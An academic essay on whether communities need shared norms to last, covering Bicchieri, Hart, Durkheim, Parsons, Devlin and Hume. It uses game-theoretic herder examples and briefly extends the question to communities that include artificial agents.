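# Whether Communities Need Norms to Last, and Whether This Holds for Communities of Humans and Machines

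## What it means for a community to need norms

Many sociologists, philosophers and evolutionary theorists hold that no human community can last without norms, the shared rules of conduct that its members expect one another to follow. Suppose the households of a village graze their cows on one pasture, which can feed ten cows from each household and not many more. Any single household would do better with fifteen, but if they all send fifteen, the pasture turns to mud. Everyone knows the limit, and when a household exceeds it, the neighbours notice and complain. The claim is that if the village loses this shared understanding, then the village, or something important about it, will not last.

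The claim that communities need norms to last is much more plausible under some meanings of "norm", "last" and "need" than under others, and writers on the subject use all three words in more than one way.

### What counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it (and may punish or reward them accordingly). A herder who grazes only ten cows because her neighbours do, and because they think she should, is following a norm in this sense. If she found out that half the village was grazing fifteen, she would graze fifteen too.

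A norm defined this way can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. They would not have gone to such trouble to avoid the rules of sharing and returning favours unless they believed those rules existed.

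One objection is that Bicchieri starts from individual attitudes when some norms must already be in place. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, discusses another of Bicchieri's cases, a new mother in Sierra Leone who has learned that the first milk is good for a newborn but still withholds it because her mother-in-law and the older women disapprove. Their opinion presumably counts because the village already has norms about who has a say over babies. The objection seems right, but it counts only against the idea that norms reduce to individual attitudes, and one can use Bicchieri's definition to recognise a norm without accepting that idea.

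In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished a social rule from a shared habit by how members treat a breach. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) explains that members criticise anyone who departs from a rule, regard the criticism as legitimate, and treat the pattern of behaviour as a standard for the whole group, whereas people can share a habit without noticing. A man who accepts the rule that men bare their heads in church takes off his own hat, tells others they ought to, and sees nothing improper in a reproach when he forgets. He need not think the rule morally right. Shapiro stresses that people may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, tradition, or a wish to do as others do, and that a judge may apply the law for the salary.

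Both definitions depend on facts about people's minds. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), Westra and Andrews try to avoid this. They think the debate over whether chimpanzees have norms has stalled partly because researchers disagree about which mental capacities norms require. Instead of "norm", they define a "normative regularity" as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a ...". A pattern is socially maintained when others respond to conformity or breaches in ways that make conforming worthwhile, such as praise or punishment. People react when someone jumps a queue or talks loudly on the phone at a funeral, but not when someone opens a door with their left hand. Savannah animals all gather at the same watering hole in the dry season, but this is not a normative regularity because the scarcity of water is enough to explain it.

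The three definitions agree in most ordinary cases, including the village pasture, but differ in some unusual ones. Westra and Andrews describe someone who learns to walk up an escalator because people who stand still get jostled. That can be a normative regularity, but it is a rule in Hart's sense only if the jostlers also think the person standing is in the wrong. The Ik present the opposite difficulty, because an observer who recorded only their behaviour would see furtive hunting and very little sharing, and might miss the norm altogether. The course notes *Norms-like Patterns* also object that a pattern sustained only by rewards and punishments gives nobody any other reason to conform. This is a fair point about what it is to be guided by a norm, but it matters less for whether communities need norms, which is largely a question about what holds behaviour in place.

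A working definition can draw on all three. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group share, expect one another to follow, and back with approval or sanctions. A sanction is any penalty or reward that members give for breaking or keeping a rule, from a frown to expulsion.

### Habits, conventions and laws

Members of a group sometimes behave alike only because their habits happen to converge. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of people in Pittsburgh, who wear coats in winter and expect one another to keep doing so, though each would wear a coat whatever the others did. Hart's example, in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, is of people who all go to the tavern on Saturday nights.

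A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several workable ways of coordinating, which each person follows because the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of conventions in 1969. Nobody has to make people follow a convention. A trader who uses the wrong hand signal on the exchange floor commits no offence, but she fails to get her shares. Norms, by contrast, often conflict with self-interest. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of taxes. A person who pays none can still use the services that everyone else's taxes pay for, and is then a free rider, someone who enjoys what others' cooperation produces without contributing.

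The same kind of behaviour can be an optional fashion in one community and a norm in another. Casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, while a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes.

Laws are explicit rules that the state lays down and officials enforce with formal penalties. Most norms have no author or date, and people enforce them through means such as gossip and ridicule. The two often overlap, as when a country's traffic code and its drivers' disapproval both keep cars on one side of the road. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart divides law into rules that impose duties, as a simple grazing limit does, and rules that confer powers, such as the power to create new duties. On Shapiro's reading of Hart, law cannot fully replace norms. Ordinary citizens may obey merely to avoid punishment, but a legal system exists only if its officials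 accept its rules as standards, so some people in the system must be following a norm.

### What lasts, and how strong the need is

A community is a set of agents who interact repeatedly, depend on one another and can tell members from outsiders. Westra and Andrews leave the term open and ask each researcher to say which population they mean and why. The definition used here deliberately leaves out norms. If it included them, the claim that communities need norms would be true by definition, and observing real communities could not show it to be false. This is called definitional necessity, meaning that norms are required because a group without them would not be called a community. It is easy to establish but tells us very little about real communities.

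Conditional necessity is a stronger and riskier claim. Under it, norms are required as long as certain facts about the members and their world hold, for instance that grass is limited and people are tempted to take more than their share. A single community that lasted without norms while those facts held would refute it. A more modest claim is that norms give a survival advantage, meaning that communities with norms last longer on average, though some without them may last too. Since one such exception would not refute this claim, testing it requires comparing many communities.

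What is supposed to last also varies. It may be the members and their descendants, an organisation such as a village council, or a way of life. Suppose the villagers stop keeping to the limit of ten cows and the pasture fails. The families move to a nearby town, find paid work and do reasonably well, but the council dissolves and nobody herds cows any more. The claim that the village needed its grazing norm in order to last is then true of the way of life but false of the people.

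Whether a community needs a particular norm also depends on its conditions. If the households had divided the pasture and fenced their plots, they could have kept herding without a shared limit on cows. But fences work best where neighbours respect them, which looks like another norm. Saying that a community needs a particular norm is therefore different from saying that it needs some norms, and most of the interesting arguments concern the latter claim.

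Norms appear to exist in every human culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), but this does not show that communities need them. A norm's usefulness also does not explain how it arose. *Social Norms* (2011), from the same encyclopedia, describes this as a standard criticism of theories that explain norms by their functions, and adds that many norms are inefficient or harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities. A community might therefore need norms and still be better off without many of the ones it has.

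### The problem of order as a game

The argument that communities need norms usually starts with a question associated with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, which is how people who each pursue their own ends manage to live together. Social scientists call this the problem of order. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of it from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

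Two herders, Ada and Ben, each decide whether to hold back or overgraze. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the table, Ada's payoff comes first.

| | Ben holds back | Ben overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada overgrazes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ada does better by overgrazing whether Ben holds back (5 rather than 3) or overgrazes (1 rather than 0). The same is true for Ben, so both overgraze and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. Mutual overgrazing is the game's only equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing only their own action.

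Now suppose that a herder who holds back fines a neighbour who does not. Call the fine *f*. Overgrazing against a cooperator now pays 5 − *f*, and this falls below 3 as soon as *f* is more than 2. With a fine of 3 the game becomes:

| | Ben holds back | Ben overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ada overgrazes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a herder who expects the other to hold back gains nothing by overgrazing. Mutual overgrazing is still an equilibrium too, because when both overgraze nobody is left to do the fining, and a herder who switches to holding back drops from 1 to 0. The dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which the herders' expectations of each other determine which of the two outcomes they reach. With a fine of 3, Ada should hold back only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to do the same. With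 a fine of *f*, she needs to put the chance above 1/(*f* − 1), so a fine of 5 lowers the threshold to one in four. No fine of this kind, however large, lowers it to zero. An outside warden who fined every overgrazer more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other herder did, but that is closer to law than to a norm.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that situations like this generate norms that solve them through sanctions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) also describes sanctions as a way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In *The Rules We Live By*, the same change can happen without fines, because people who follow a cooperative norm have different preferences. They like mutual cooperation best, and would rather both sides defect than cheat someone who cooperates. These preferences depend on what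 they expect of others, so a person who meets a cheat may go back to playing the prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri cites experiments with repeated games of this type, in which players cooperate at high rates at first but quickly stop once some of them defect.

Some doubt that any such model captures what a norm is. Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria* surveys theories that treat norms as devices for choosing among equilibria, and concludes that traditional rational choice theory cannot fully explain why norms motivate people. The payoff tables do not include Ada's thought that Ben was wrong to overgraze. They also leave out the burden of imposing fines. Confronting a neighbour takes time and may start a feud, so each herder would rather someone else did it, and deciding who will punish becomes a separate problem.

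### Communities with machines in them

Ada and Ben need not be human for the payoff tables to apply. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, with some independence from its operator. A mixed community is one in which people and artificial agents both act and affect one another. It can be a social network where automated accounts post and reply among human users, or an online marketplace where some sellers set prices by hand and others use software that tracks competitors' prices. In both, people and machines adjust to each other's behaviour. It is hard to say whether the software believes anything about what others expect of it, as Bicchieri's definition requires, or whether it could regard a criticism as legitimate. Anagnou and Salge, who propose tests for norms among machines, adopt a behavioural definition partly for this reason, and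 they intend it to cover groups that mix animals, people and artefacts.

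## The sociological argument that shared rules hold society together

The two herders who overgraze their pasture face a small version of the predicament Hobbes described in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagined people living with no authority over them. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so they are roughly equal, and each can hope to get what the others want. When two people want the same thing, they become enemies. Even someone who would be content with a modest share has reason to strike first, because a neighbour may be about to. Hobbes called this a war of every man against every man, and thought people could escape it only by agreeing to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

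Sociologists took up Hobbes's problem but mostly rejected his solution. Émile Durkheim, writing in France in the 1890s, and Talcott Parsons, writing in the United States from the 1930s, both argued that fear of a sovereign and the benefits of cooperation were not enough to hold a society together, and that its members also had to share rules they regarded as binding.

### Durkheim on solidarity, contracts and anomie

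In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Durkheim distinguished two sources of social solidarity, the bonds that attach people to a society. Mechanical solidarity comes from likeness. In a small society where everyone does much the same work and worships the same gods, people share most of their beliefs and moral feelings. Durkheim called these shared beliefs and feelings the collective conscience. Organic solidarity comes from the division of labour. A baker and a railway clerk may agree about very little, but each depends on other people's work to live as they do.

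Durkheim could not observe solidarity directly, so he used law as a visible sign of it. Where people are bound mainly by their likeness, he expected mostly penal law, because a crime offends feelings that nearly everyone has. Where people depend on one another's specialised work, he expected more law of the kind that makes a debtor pay or a builder repair a bad wall. Thomas, in *Social solidarity and the enforcement of morality revisited*, explains that Durkheim thought punishment mattered less for its effect on criminals than for its effect on honest people, whose shared feelings it strengthens. Durkheim thought the bonds between them would loosen without it. Thomas also objects that Durkheim assumed a society's laws match its morality and that both are beneficial. American segregation laws may have expressed what much of the population felt, but it is hard to believe that American society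 would have fallen apart without them.

Durkheim argued that even a society based on exchange needs shared rules, because not everything in a contract is contractual. He was replying to the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that industrial societies could rest largely on free contracts between individuals. Suppose a herder agrees to sell a neighbour milk every week for a year. They have probably not settled what happens if the cow falls ill, or if the buyer was drunk when they made the deal. Law and custom supply the answers. They also supply the more basic rule that a promise made in January still binds in June, unless it was made at knifepoint. The two could not create that rule by signing a second contract to honour the first, because the second would bind them only if the rule already existed.

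Durkheim also thought that self-interest changes too easily to bind people together well. If I deal with you only because it benefits me, I will turn against you when that benefits me more. This seems to overlook long-term interests. Two people who expect to trade for thirty years have an interest in each other's goodwill that can survive many small temptations. The point about contracts is stronger because it applies to long partnerships as well as short ones. But it leaves open whether people must regard the background rules as binding or merely expect others to follow them.

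Durkheim used the word "anomie" for a condition in which shared rules are missing or weak. In the 1893 book he blamed it for commercial crises and for the conflict between employers and workers, whose relations had changed faster than the rules governing them. In *Suicide* (1897) he argued that suicides rose during financial crashes and also during sudden booms, which poverty could not explain. He reasoned that human wants have no natural limit, so people are content only when shared rules establish roughly what someone in their position can expect. A sudden change of fortune in either direction upsets those expectations. If he was right, weak rules can make people miserable. But the European societies he studied survived both the crashes and the booms, so his figures are not evidence that anomie ends a society.

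### Parsons on self-interest and force

Parsons gave the problem of order its place in modern sociology with *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He was arguing against what he called the utilitarian theory of action, in which individuals each choose efficient means to their own ends. *Durkheim and The Structure of Social Action* (1979) lists the "randomness of ends" among that theory's defining elements. This means that the theory does not explain how one person's wants relate to another's, and so gives no reason to expect them to fit together. A theorist could try to fill the gap by holding that biology or circumstances determine what people want, but then people no longer choose their ends. Parsons called this the utilitarian dilemma. *Social Theory Applied* (2013), following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, distinguishes this dilemma from the Hobbesian problem of how people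 who treat one another purely as means could live in order.

Parsons thought they could not do so for long. If other people matter to me only as means or obstacles, force and fraud will often be the easiest way to get what I want, and everyone ends up in the herders' dilemma. Hobbes proposed that people agree on a sovereign. Parsons objected that to do this they would have to consider everyone's situation together, whereas in the rest of Hobbes's theory they pursue their own immediate ends.

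Even if a sovereign exists, one ruler cannot watch a whole country and needs soldiers and officials. If they obey only for pay, a rival can outbid the ruler. If they obey only from fear, someone has to frighten them, and that person needs a reason to be loyal too. So, the argument goes, some people must do their jobs partly because they think they should. Hart similarly claims that a legal system needs officials who accept its rules as standards.

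Parsons (1951) argues in *The Social System* that people need common standards to make sense of each other's conduct, because what each person does depends on what they expect the other to do. In his account, their dealings are stable when following a standard satisfies a person's own sense of what is right and also earns the approval of others. He called such a standard "institutionalised". For example, a nurse has two reasons to report her own mistakes if she thinks she ought to and her colleagues would think less of her if she did not. If one reason fails, the other may still hold. Parsons thought people could acquire such standards because they are born able to learn many different ways of life and are sensitive from infancy to what others think of them.

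Parsons accepted that some members of a group may stay in it only because it is useful to them. If that attitude predominated, he thought, the group would tend to dissolve. But he also defined a "collectivity" as people who share values and feel responsible for living up to them, which makes his claim nearly true by definition. Two peoples could trade peacefully at a river crossing for a century, each purely for its own advantage, and never form a collectivity under this definition.

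### The functional prerequisites of a society

David Aberle, Marion Levy and three colleagues made the most explicit version of the argument in "The Functional Prerequisites of a Society", a 1950 article in the journal *Ethics*. A functional prerequisite is something that must be done for a society to continue, regardless of who does it or how. The article defines a society as a group of people who share a self-sufficient system of action that can outlast any individual. The group must also recruit at least some of its members through births, which excludes monasteries and armies.

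To work out what a society needs to last, Aberle and his colleagues asked what would end one. They found four conditions: the members may die out or scatter, they may become so apathetic that they stop doing what the society requires, they may fall into a war of all against all, or another society may absorb them. In the last case every member might survive, so the system of action has to last, not only the people in it.

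They derived nine prerequisites from these, including communication, the raising of children, a division of roles and the control of disruptive behaviour. One is the normative regulation of means, meaning shared rules about how members may pursue their goals. Suppose everyone in a society wants land but there is no accepted way to acquire it. Some people will give up, which leads towards apathy, and others will take what they can, which leads towards war.

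Parsons used a looser version of the scheme. He thought a society needed only a sufficient proportion of its members to do their part. Scattered rule-breaking would make it less efficient without threatening its stability, but he saw organised rule-breaking as a danger. He admitted that in most cases nobody knew where the limits lay.

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A society ends if its members die out or scatter, if they stop caring enough to take part, if they fall into a war of all against all, or if another society absorbs them.
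2. To prevent this, enough members must do the work that others rely on and refrain from seriously disrupting it.
3. People's wants conflict, and nothing they are born with guarantees that they will behave in this way.
4. Self-interest and force, even in combination, cannot make enough people behave in this way for generations. (This is the weakest premise.)
5. Shared rules that members accept as binding and back with sanctions can do it, and nothing else can.
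6. So no society lasts without such rules.

Rules are necessary in this argument but not sufficient, since a stronger neighbour may conquer a society whose rules work very well.

Premise 4 is the weakest because it has to exclude every mixture of interest and force, and most arguments for it address only one or the other. Durkheim's point that interests change is a problem for the view that interest alone holds society together, and the question of who guards the guards is a problem for the view that force alone does. Neither excludes a society that combines the two, in which soldiers have pensions to lose and traders expect to deal with each other again.

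Aberle and his colleagues partly avoided this problem by defining a war of all against all as any situation in which members choose their means purely for efficiency, even if nobody is fighting. A society without rules about means is then at war by definition. They also argued that cooperation among such people would break down as soon as someone found it more profitable to exploit or kill the others, but this is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence.

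### Substitutes, origins and unruly people

In 1949 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a society does not necessarily need the particular institutions it has, because other arrangements may do the same job. He called these functional alternatives. For example, the bosses who ran political machines in American cities gave poor families food, jobs and help with the law in exchange for votes. A public welfare office can provide much of the same help.

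Smikun (2000), in *Timeless Moral Imperatives in Causal Analysis of Social Functioning*, points out that Merton was dealing with two claims. One is that particular institutions are indispensable, and the other is that certain functions are indispensable, whichever institutions perform them. A defender of the argument can give up the first claim and keep the second. The village that fences its plots, for example, still needs some norms.

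This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how one describes the function. If the function is "normative regulation", only norms could perform it. If the function is to keep conflict below the level at which a society falls apart, other things might perform it too. For instance, where power is spread fairly evenly, nobody can safely rob anyone else, and that may restrain even people who have no scruples. Smikun thinks enduring moral values must give Western societies their continuity, because their institutions have changed so much. But he accepts that the content of these values changes, and he does not consider whether language, territory or descent might provide the continuity instead.

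The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster developed the criticism that a norm's usefulness does not explain how it arose. In work from around 1980, he set out what a proper functional explanation must show. The practice must have an effect that benefits the group. The people producing the effect must not intend it, and the group must not recognise that the practice causes it. Finally, the effect must keep the practice going through a causal process that runs through the group. Merton had suggested that Hopi rain ceremonies strengthen the group by bringing scattered people together. This may well be true, but on Elster's account it does not explain why the Hopi hold the ceremonies unless the greater unity somehow causes them to continue. Elster thought social scientists very rarely showed this last step.

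The philosopher G.A. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism, for instance if a practice reliably appears when it would be useful and not otherwise. A simpler reply is that societies could need norms however those norms arose, since a society might depend on a rule it acquired by accident. Elster's objection does show, though, that one cannot infer that a rule is useful from the fact that it exists, or that a society will develop a rule from the fact that it needs one. In the evolutionary argument, the proposed mechanism is that groups without useful norms die out or copy their neighbours.

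In "The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology" (1961), Dennis Wrong argued that Parsons and others had answered Hobbes's question of how social order is possible so thoroughly that they had lost sight of the problem. If people simply absorb their society's rules and crave one another's approval, it is hard to see why order was ever in doubt. Wrong drew on Freud, who held that a person who has internalized a rule may still want to break it, and may break it and feel guilty. Learning rules in childhood does not remove lust, ambition or resentment.

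Wrong's objection is fair as a criticism of emphasis, though Parsons did write at length about deviance and treated complete conformity and complete anomie as the ends of a scale. The objection mainly weakens premise 5, because if people absorb rules less thoroughly than Parsons supposed, shared rules may be less able to secure order by themselves. The rest of the argument is less affected, since unruly people need rules at least as much as docile ones do, and they need sanctions more.

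### Devlin, Hart and the cement of society

These ideas were tested in a dispute about English criminal law. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults, arguing that some private morality is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin (1959) rejected this principle in his lecture *The Enforcement of Morals*. He took no position there on the recommendation itself, and publicly supported it a few years later.

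Devlin held that "without shared ideas on politics, morals, and ethics no society can exist". He argued that people without fundamental agreement about good and evil will fail to create a society, and that a society that loses this agreement will disintegrate. He compared immorality with treason, arguing that a society may suppress treason because it needs a government, and that it needs an established morality just as much. He concluded that its right to legislate against vice can have no fixed limit. One man getting drunk at home every night is no great danger, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if a quarter or half of the population did the same.

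Devlin's main example was marriage. Every society has to decide whether a man may have more than one wife. England chose monogamy for Christian reasons, and Devlin compared it to part of a house that nobody could now remove without bringing the house down. Here he moves from claiming that a society needs some rule about marriage to claiming that it needs the one it has, which is much harder to defend. Devlin himself mentioned a case that counts against the second claim. The English had once thought heresy would destroy society, but by 1959 they regarded a man's religion as his own affair.

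Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) and later essays, doubting the principle as well as the facts. He argued that if a society exists mainly to persecute a minority, it might be better for it to disintegrate. But his main reply was to ask what kind of claim Devlin was making. *Legislating Morality* (Bassham, 2012) presents this question as a choice between three readings of the claim.

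On the first interpretation, Devlin's claim is true by definition, and he did say that society "means a community of ideas". If a society is its shared morality, any change in that morality replaces one society with another, so England would have become a different society each time its people changed their minds about divorce. This doesn't show whether the change is bad or whether the law should prevent it.

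The second reading, which Hart called the disintegration thesis and also found in Durkheim, is the factual claim that a society will fall apart or become much weaker if it loses its common morality. Hart said that Devlin had offered no serious evidence for this. Several European countries had long since stopped punishing homosexual acts without disintegrating. In a 1967 essay, Hart suggested looking for evidence that people who drop the traditional rules about sex also become more violent or dishonest, or that groups with different moralities cannot live together peacefully.

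On the third reading, the majority has a right to protect a moral environment it values. This conservative thesis does not require showing that society would collapse. But it concerns whether a way of life lasts, and a society might lose one way of life and do well with another.

Devlin clarified in a footnote to the 1965 republication of his lecture that he did not think every departure from shared morality threatened society, any more than every subversive act did. He meant that both were "capable in their nature of threatening the existence of society", so neither could be permanently beyond the law. Hart thought this was a trick, because Devlin seemed to use the public's disgust to show both that an act might threaten society and that it did. Bassham disagrees, and reads Devlin as using disgust only to help decide whether to punish an act, after establishing that the law could consider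 it. Even so, a lawmaker who wants to punish a private act must at some point show that it is a significant danger, and Bassham concludes that Devlin never showed this.

Bassham could also draw on fifty more years of history. Devlin had argued that most people take their morality as a whole, usually from religion, so that losing one part weakens the rest. Since then religious belief has fallen sharply in much of Europe. In a 2005 survey, 23% of Swedes and 38% of people in the United Kingdom said they believed in God. Many countries have also relaxed their laws on divorce, pornography and homosexuality. Bassham finds no sign that people who gave up the old religious or sexual rules also gave up the rest of morality, or that these societies came close to falling apart. He scores the debate two and a half points to one for Hart, and Devlin's point comes from a separate argument about the limits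 of criminal law.

Some writers still defend the disintegration thesis in other forms. Steven Lukes and Devyani Prabhat argue in a 2012 paper that Durkheim's version is at least partly a defensible empirical claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*. *A Durkheimian Interpretation of Legal Moralism According to Jonathan Haidt* finds the thesis in the work of Haidt, an American psychologist, but concludes that it still lacks adequate evidence.

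Bassham's evidence is strong against Devlin's claim that a society cannot lose part of its morality without losing the rest. It is much weaker against the general claim that societies need shared rules, because Sweden and Britain dropped only some of theirs, mostly about sex and religion, and kept the ones against killing, stealing and cheating. Hart never denied that a society needs rules like these, and his own argument for them starts from a few plain facts about human beings.

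## Hart's argument that human needs make some rules indispensable

Hart built his argument on a remark by the Scottish philosopher David Hume in *Of Political Society* (1751). Hume wrote that people cannot survive without associating with one another, and that they could never associate if they paid no regard to "the laws of equity and justice". He noted that even robbers and pirates must follow rules among themselves to keep the gang together. He thought justice between countries was useful but less necessary than justice between individuals, because a country can manage without dealing with its neighbours and can even last through a general war.

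### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume used "justice" mainly to mean respect for property and promises. He thought people need it only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. He identified these conditions by imagining each one absent in turn.

In *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume supposes that nature gives everyone more than they could want. Nobody would claim anything as their own, because anyone who lost a thing could take another just as good. People already treat air this way. He then supposes that everyone cares about everyone else as much as about themselves. Nobody would ask for a promise from a neighbour who would help anyway, or put up a boundary stone between their fields. At the other extreme, he considers a famine so severe that most people will die however carefully they share, and a decent man who falls among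 ruffians. Hume thought that respect for property stops being useful in these cases and that people may take what they need to stay alive. Ordinary life lies between the extremes, with moderate scarcity and limited generosity.

These conditions cause trouble mainly over possessions, as Hume had explained in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Nobody can steal your peace of mind, and someone who breaks your leg doesn't gain a better one, but someone who takes your cow can use it himself. Hume did not think people were especially selfish, but he argued that kindness to one's own family sets families against each other almost as much as selfishness would, as when a father steals grain for his children.

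Hume's remedy was a shared understanding that people leave one another's possessions alone. He compared it to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised to. The comparison is imperfect because a rower who stops pulling gets nowhere, whereas a thief does very well if everyone else respects property. Respect for property therefore has to be a norm rather than a convention like rowing together.

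Hume also assumed rough equality. He thought that if people lived alongside rational creatures too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment, people should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. The relationship would be one of command and obedience, which he did not count as society.

### From five facts to a few rules

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart turned these thoughts into an argument about what any lasting society must contain. He started from the fact that most people, most of the time, want to go on living. He thought anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes this, since the question is not about "a suicide club", but he did not claim that survival is humanity's proper purpose. Given that people want to survive, five facts about them and their world give them reason to have certain rules, which Hart called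 the "minimum content of natural law", after the old doctrine that reason can discover how people ought to behave.

The first fact is vulnerability. People can kill and injure one another, and sometimes want to, so they need rules that restrict violence. Hart asked what point any other rules could have without these. But people might have been invulnerable. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined them with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, which would remove an obvious reason for forbidding killing.

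People are also roughly equal. Nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. This gives both the strong and the weak a reason to accept limits on what they do, provided others accept them too. If there were a few giants who hardly needed rest, they would gain far more from aggression than from compromise. The weak would have to submit to one of them on the best terms they could get, and the giants would fight each other from time to time. Hart thought relations between powerful and weak states already looked something like this.

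Third, altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules against harming others because they would never be tempted to do so, and devils who wanted to destroy others, whatever the harm to themselves, would not keep such rules. People fall somewhere in between, so they need these rules and are able to keep them. Even angels would presumably need some conventions, though. Hume pointed out that coachmen cannot pass each other on the road without rules, and well-meaning drivers would still need to know which way to turn.

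The fourth fact is that resources are limited. People have to grow or make most of what they need, and a family that sows a field needs others to stay off it until the harvest. So people need some form of property, though it need not be private, since a village may own its fields in common. If people could take food from the air, as plants do, they would not need property for this reason. All but the smallest groups also divide their work, and so need rules about exchange and promises. A smith who makes a plough in March in return for grain in September must have some reason to expect the grain.

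Finally, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that these rules benefit them, but some cannot, and everyone is sometimes tempted to break them. In Hart's view, only very small, close-knit societies can do without organised sanctions. Elsewhere, it would be foolish to keep the rules voluntarily if cheats could take advantage of those who did. The main purpose of punishment is therefore to protect people who would obey without threats. Punishment also depends on rough equality, since it works only because offenders are usually weaker than everyone else combined. Hume had argued in *Of Political Society* that people with enough foresight and self-control would never have needed a government.

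### Why Hart calls the rules a natural necessity

Hart thought a rule against violence was a natural necessity, meaning that legal systems need one as long as human beings and their world keep their main characteristics. This is the same as conditional necessity, so for other kinds of creatures, including machines, one would have to check whether the same facts hold. Hart proposed this as a third kind of statement because he found the two alternatives inadequate. He thought it was too weak to say that most legal systems just happen to forbid violence, as some happen to make drivers keep left. But he did not want to make such rules part of the definition of law, because he thought disputes about what is essential to a legal system soon become like disputes about whether chess without pawns is still chess.

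Hart uses "necessary" more broadly than philosophers who reserve it for what is true in every possible world. Green (2008) defends this usage in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*. He argues that it is misleading to call a rule merely contingent if it would take a change in human nature to make the rule unnecessary. This seems reasonable, and Hart's argument does not depend on the word "necessary".

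Hart argued that the five facts supply reasons a member of a society could give for having the rules. He accepted that there may be causal links as well. Psychologists might discover that no society can maintain a moral code unless parents feed infants in a certain way, but that would not be anyone's reason for having the code. Skubik, in *The Minimum Content of Natural Law*, quotes an example from John Eatman in which someone asks why he should want a law against theft. The answer is that other people may be willing and able to take what he owns, and that he may need it to survive.

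Hart argues from truisms about what people have reason to do, rather than from experiments, and this limits what he can establish. People often fail to do what they have reason to do, and whether a village would fall apart without certain rules is a question about causes. Hart did try to connect reasons to causes. He argued that without the protections these rules provide, people would have no reason to obey any rules voluntarily, and that unless enough people obeyed voluntarily, nobody could coerce the rest. The second step is a plausible causal claim. The first is a less reliable guide to behaviour, because people may keep obeying from habit or religious belief even if the rules do little to protect them.

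Hart's argument is also about the survival of people, and a village can end while its people live on. Someone who wants to live has a reason to keep a useful rule, but may have an equally good reason to leave the village. Herders who move to town will still need rules about violence and property there. So the argument shows that people have a reason to live under such rules somewhere, but not that any particular village has to last.

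### Do the rules really depend on all five facts?

Skubik tests Hart's facts one by one and concludes that the rules depend on fewer of them than Hart thought. He answers Hart's example of armoured bodies with an observation from Lucas, that a group of tortoises could imprison another tortoise by standing in a circle around it. They could not hurt it, but they could stop it from doing anything it wanted. So creatures with shells would still need rules, though about obstruction instead of killing. Skubik therefore ties the need for rules to whether others can damage one's interests, even if they cannot damage one's body.

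He makes similar points about the angels and the food from the air. Kind people have accidents, and they would need a way to decide who repairs the damage. Even if wood were unlimited, someone who had spent a month carving a chair would want to keep that particular chair. These objections mostly help Hart, since they suggest that creatures quite unlike us would need rules too, but they also show that Hart was too quick to say which rules would disappear.

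Skubik is less convincing when he argues that equality adds nothing once we know that people's interests are vulnerable. A giant might be slightly vulnerable to ordinary people and still find it easier to terrorise them than to compromise. How much each side can hurt the other surely affects whether the stronger side has reason to accept a rule.

Hart said little about extreme scarcity, where Hume thought justice was suspended. Skubik discusses a real case, that of the yacht *Mignonette*, which sank in the South Atlantic in July 1884 and left four people in an open boat with two tins of turnips. Nearly three weeks later the captain, Tom Dudley, proposed drawing lots to decide who should die to feed the others. One man refused. The next day Dudley killed Richard Parker, who was seventeen and close to death, and the other three survived by eating his body until a ship found them. Dudley told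 the authorities everything and was astonished when they arrested him. The court sentenced him and the mate to death for murder, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

Skubik argues that people who already have ideas of fairness can still ask whether to apply them in a disaster. The men in the boat did this when they discussed drawing lots, and part of the case for choosing Parker was that he had no wife or children to support. This is evidence against Hume's view that such rules lapse, but it is weaker evidence on whether a community could develop rules in these conditions, or last in them.

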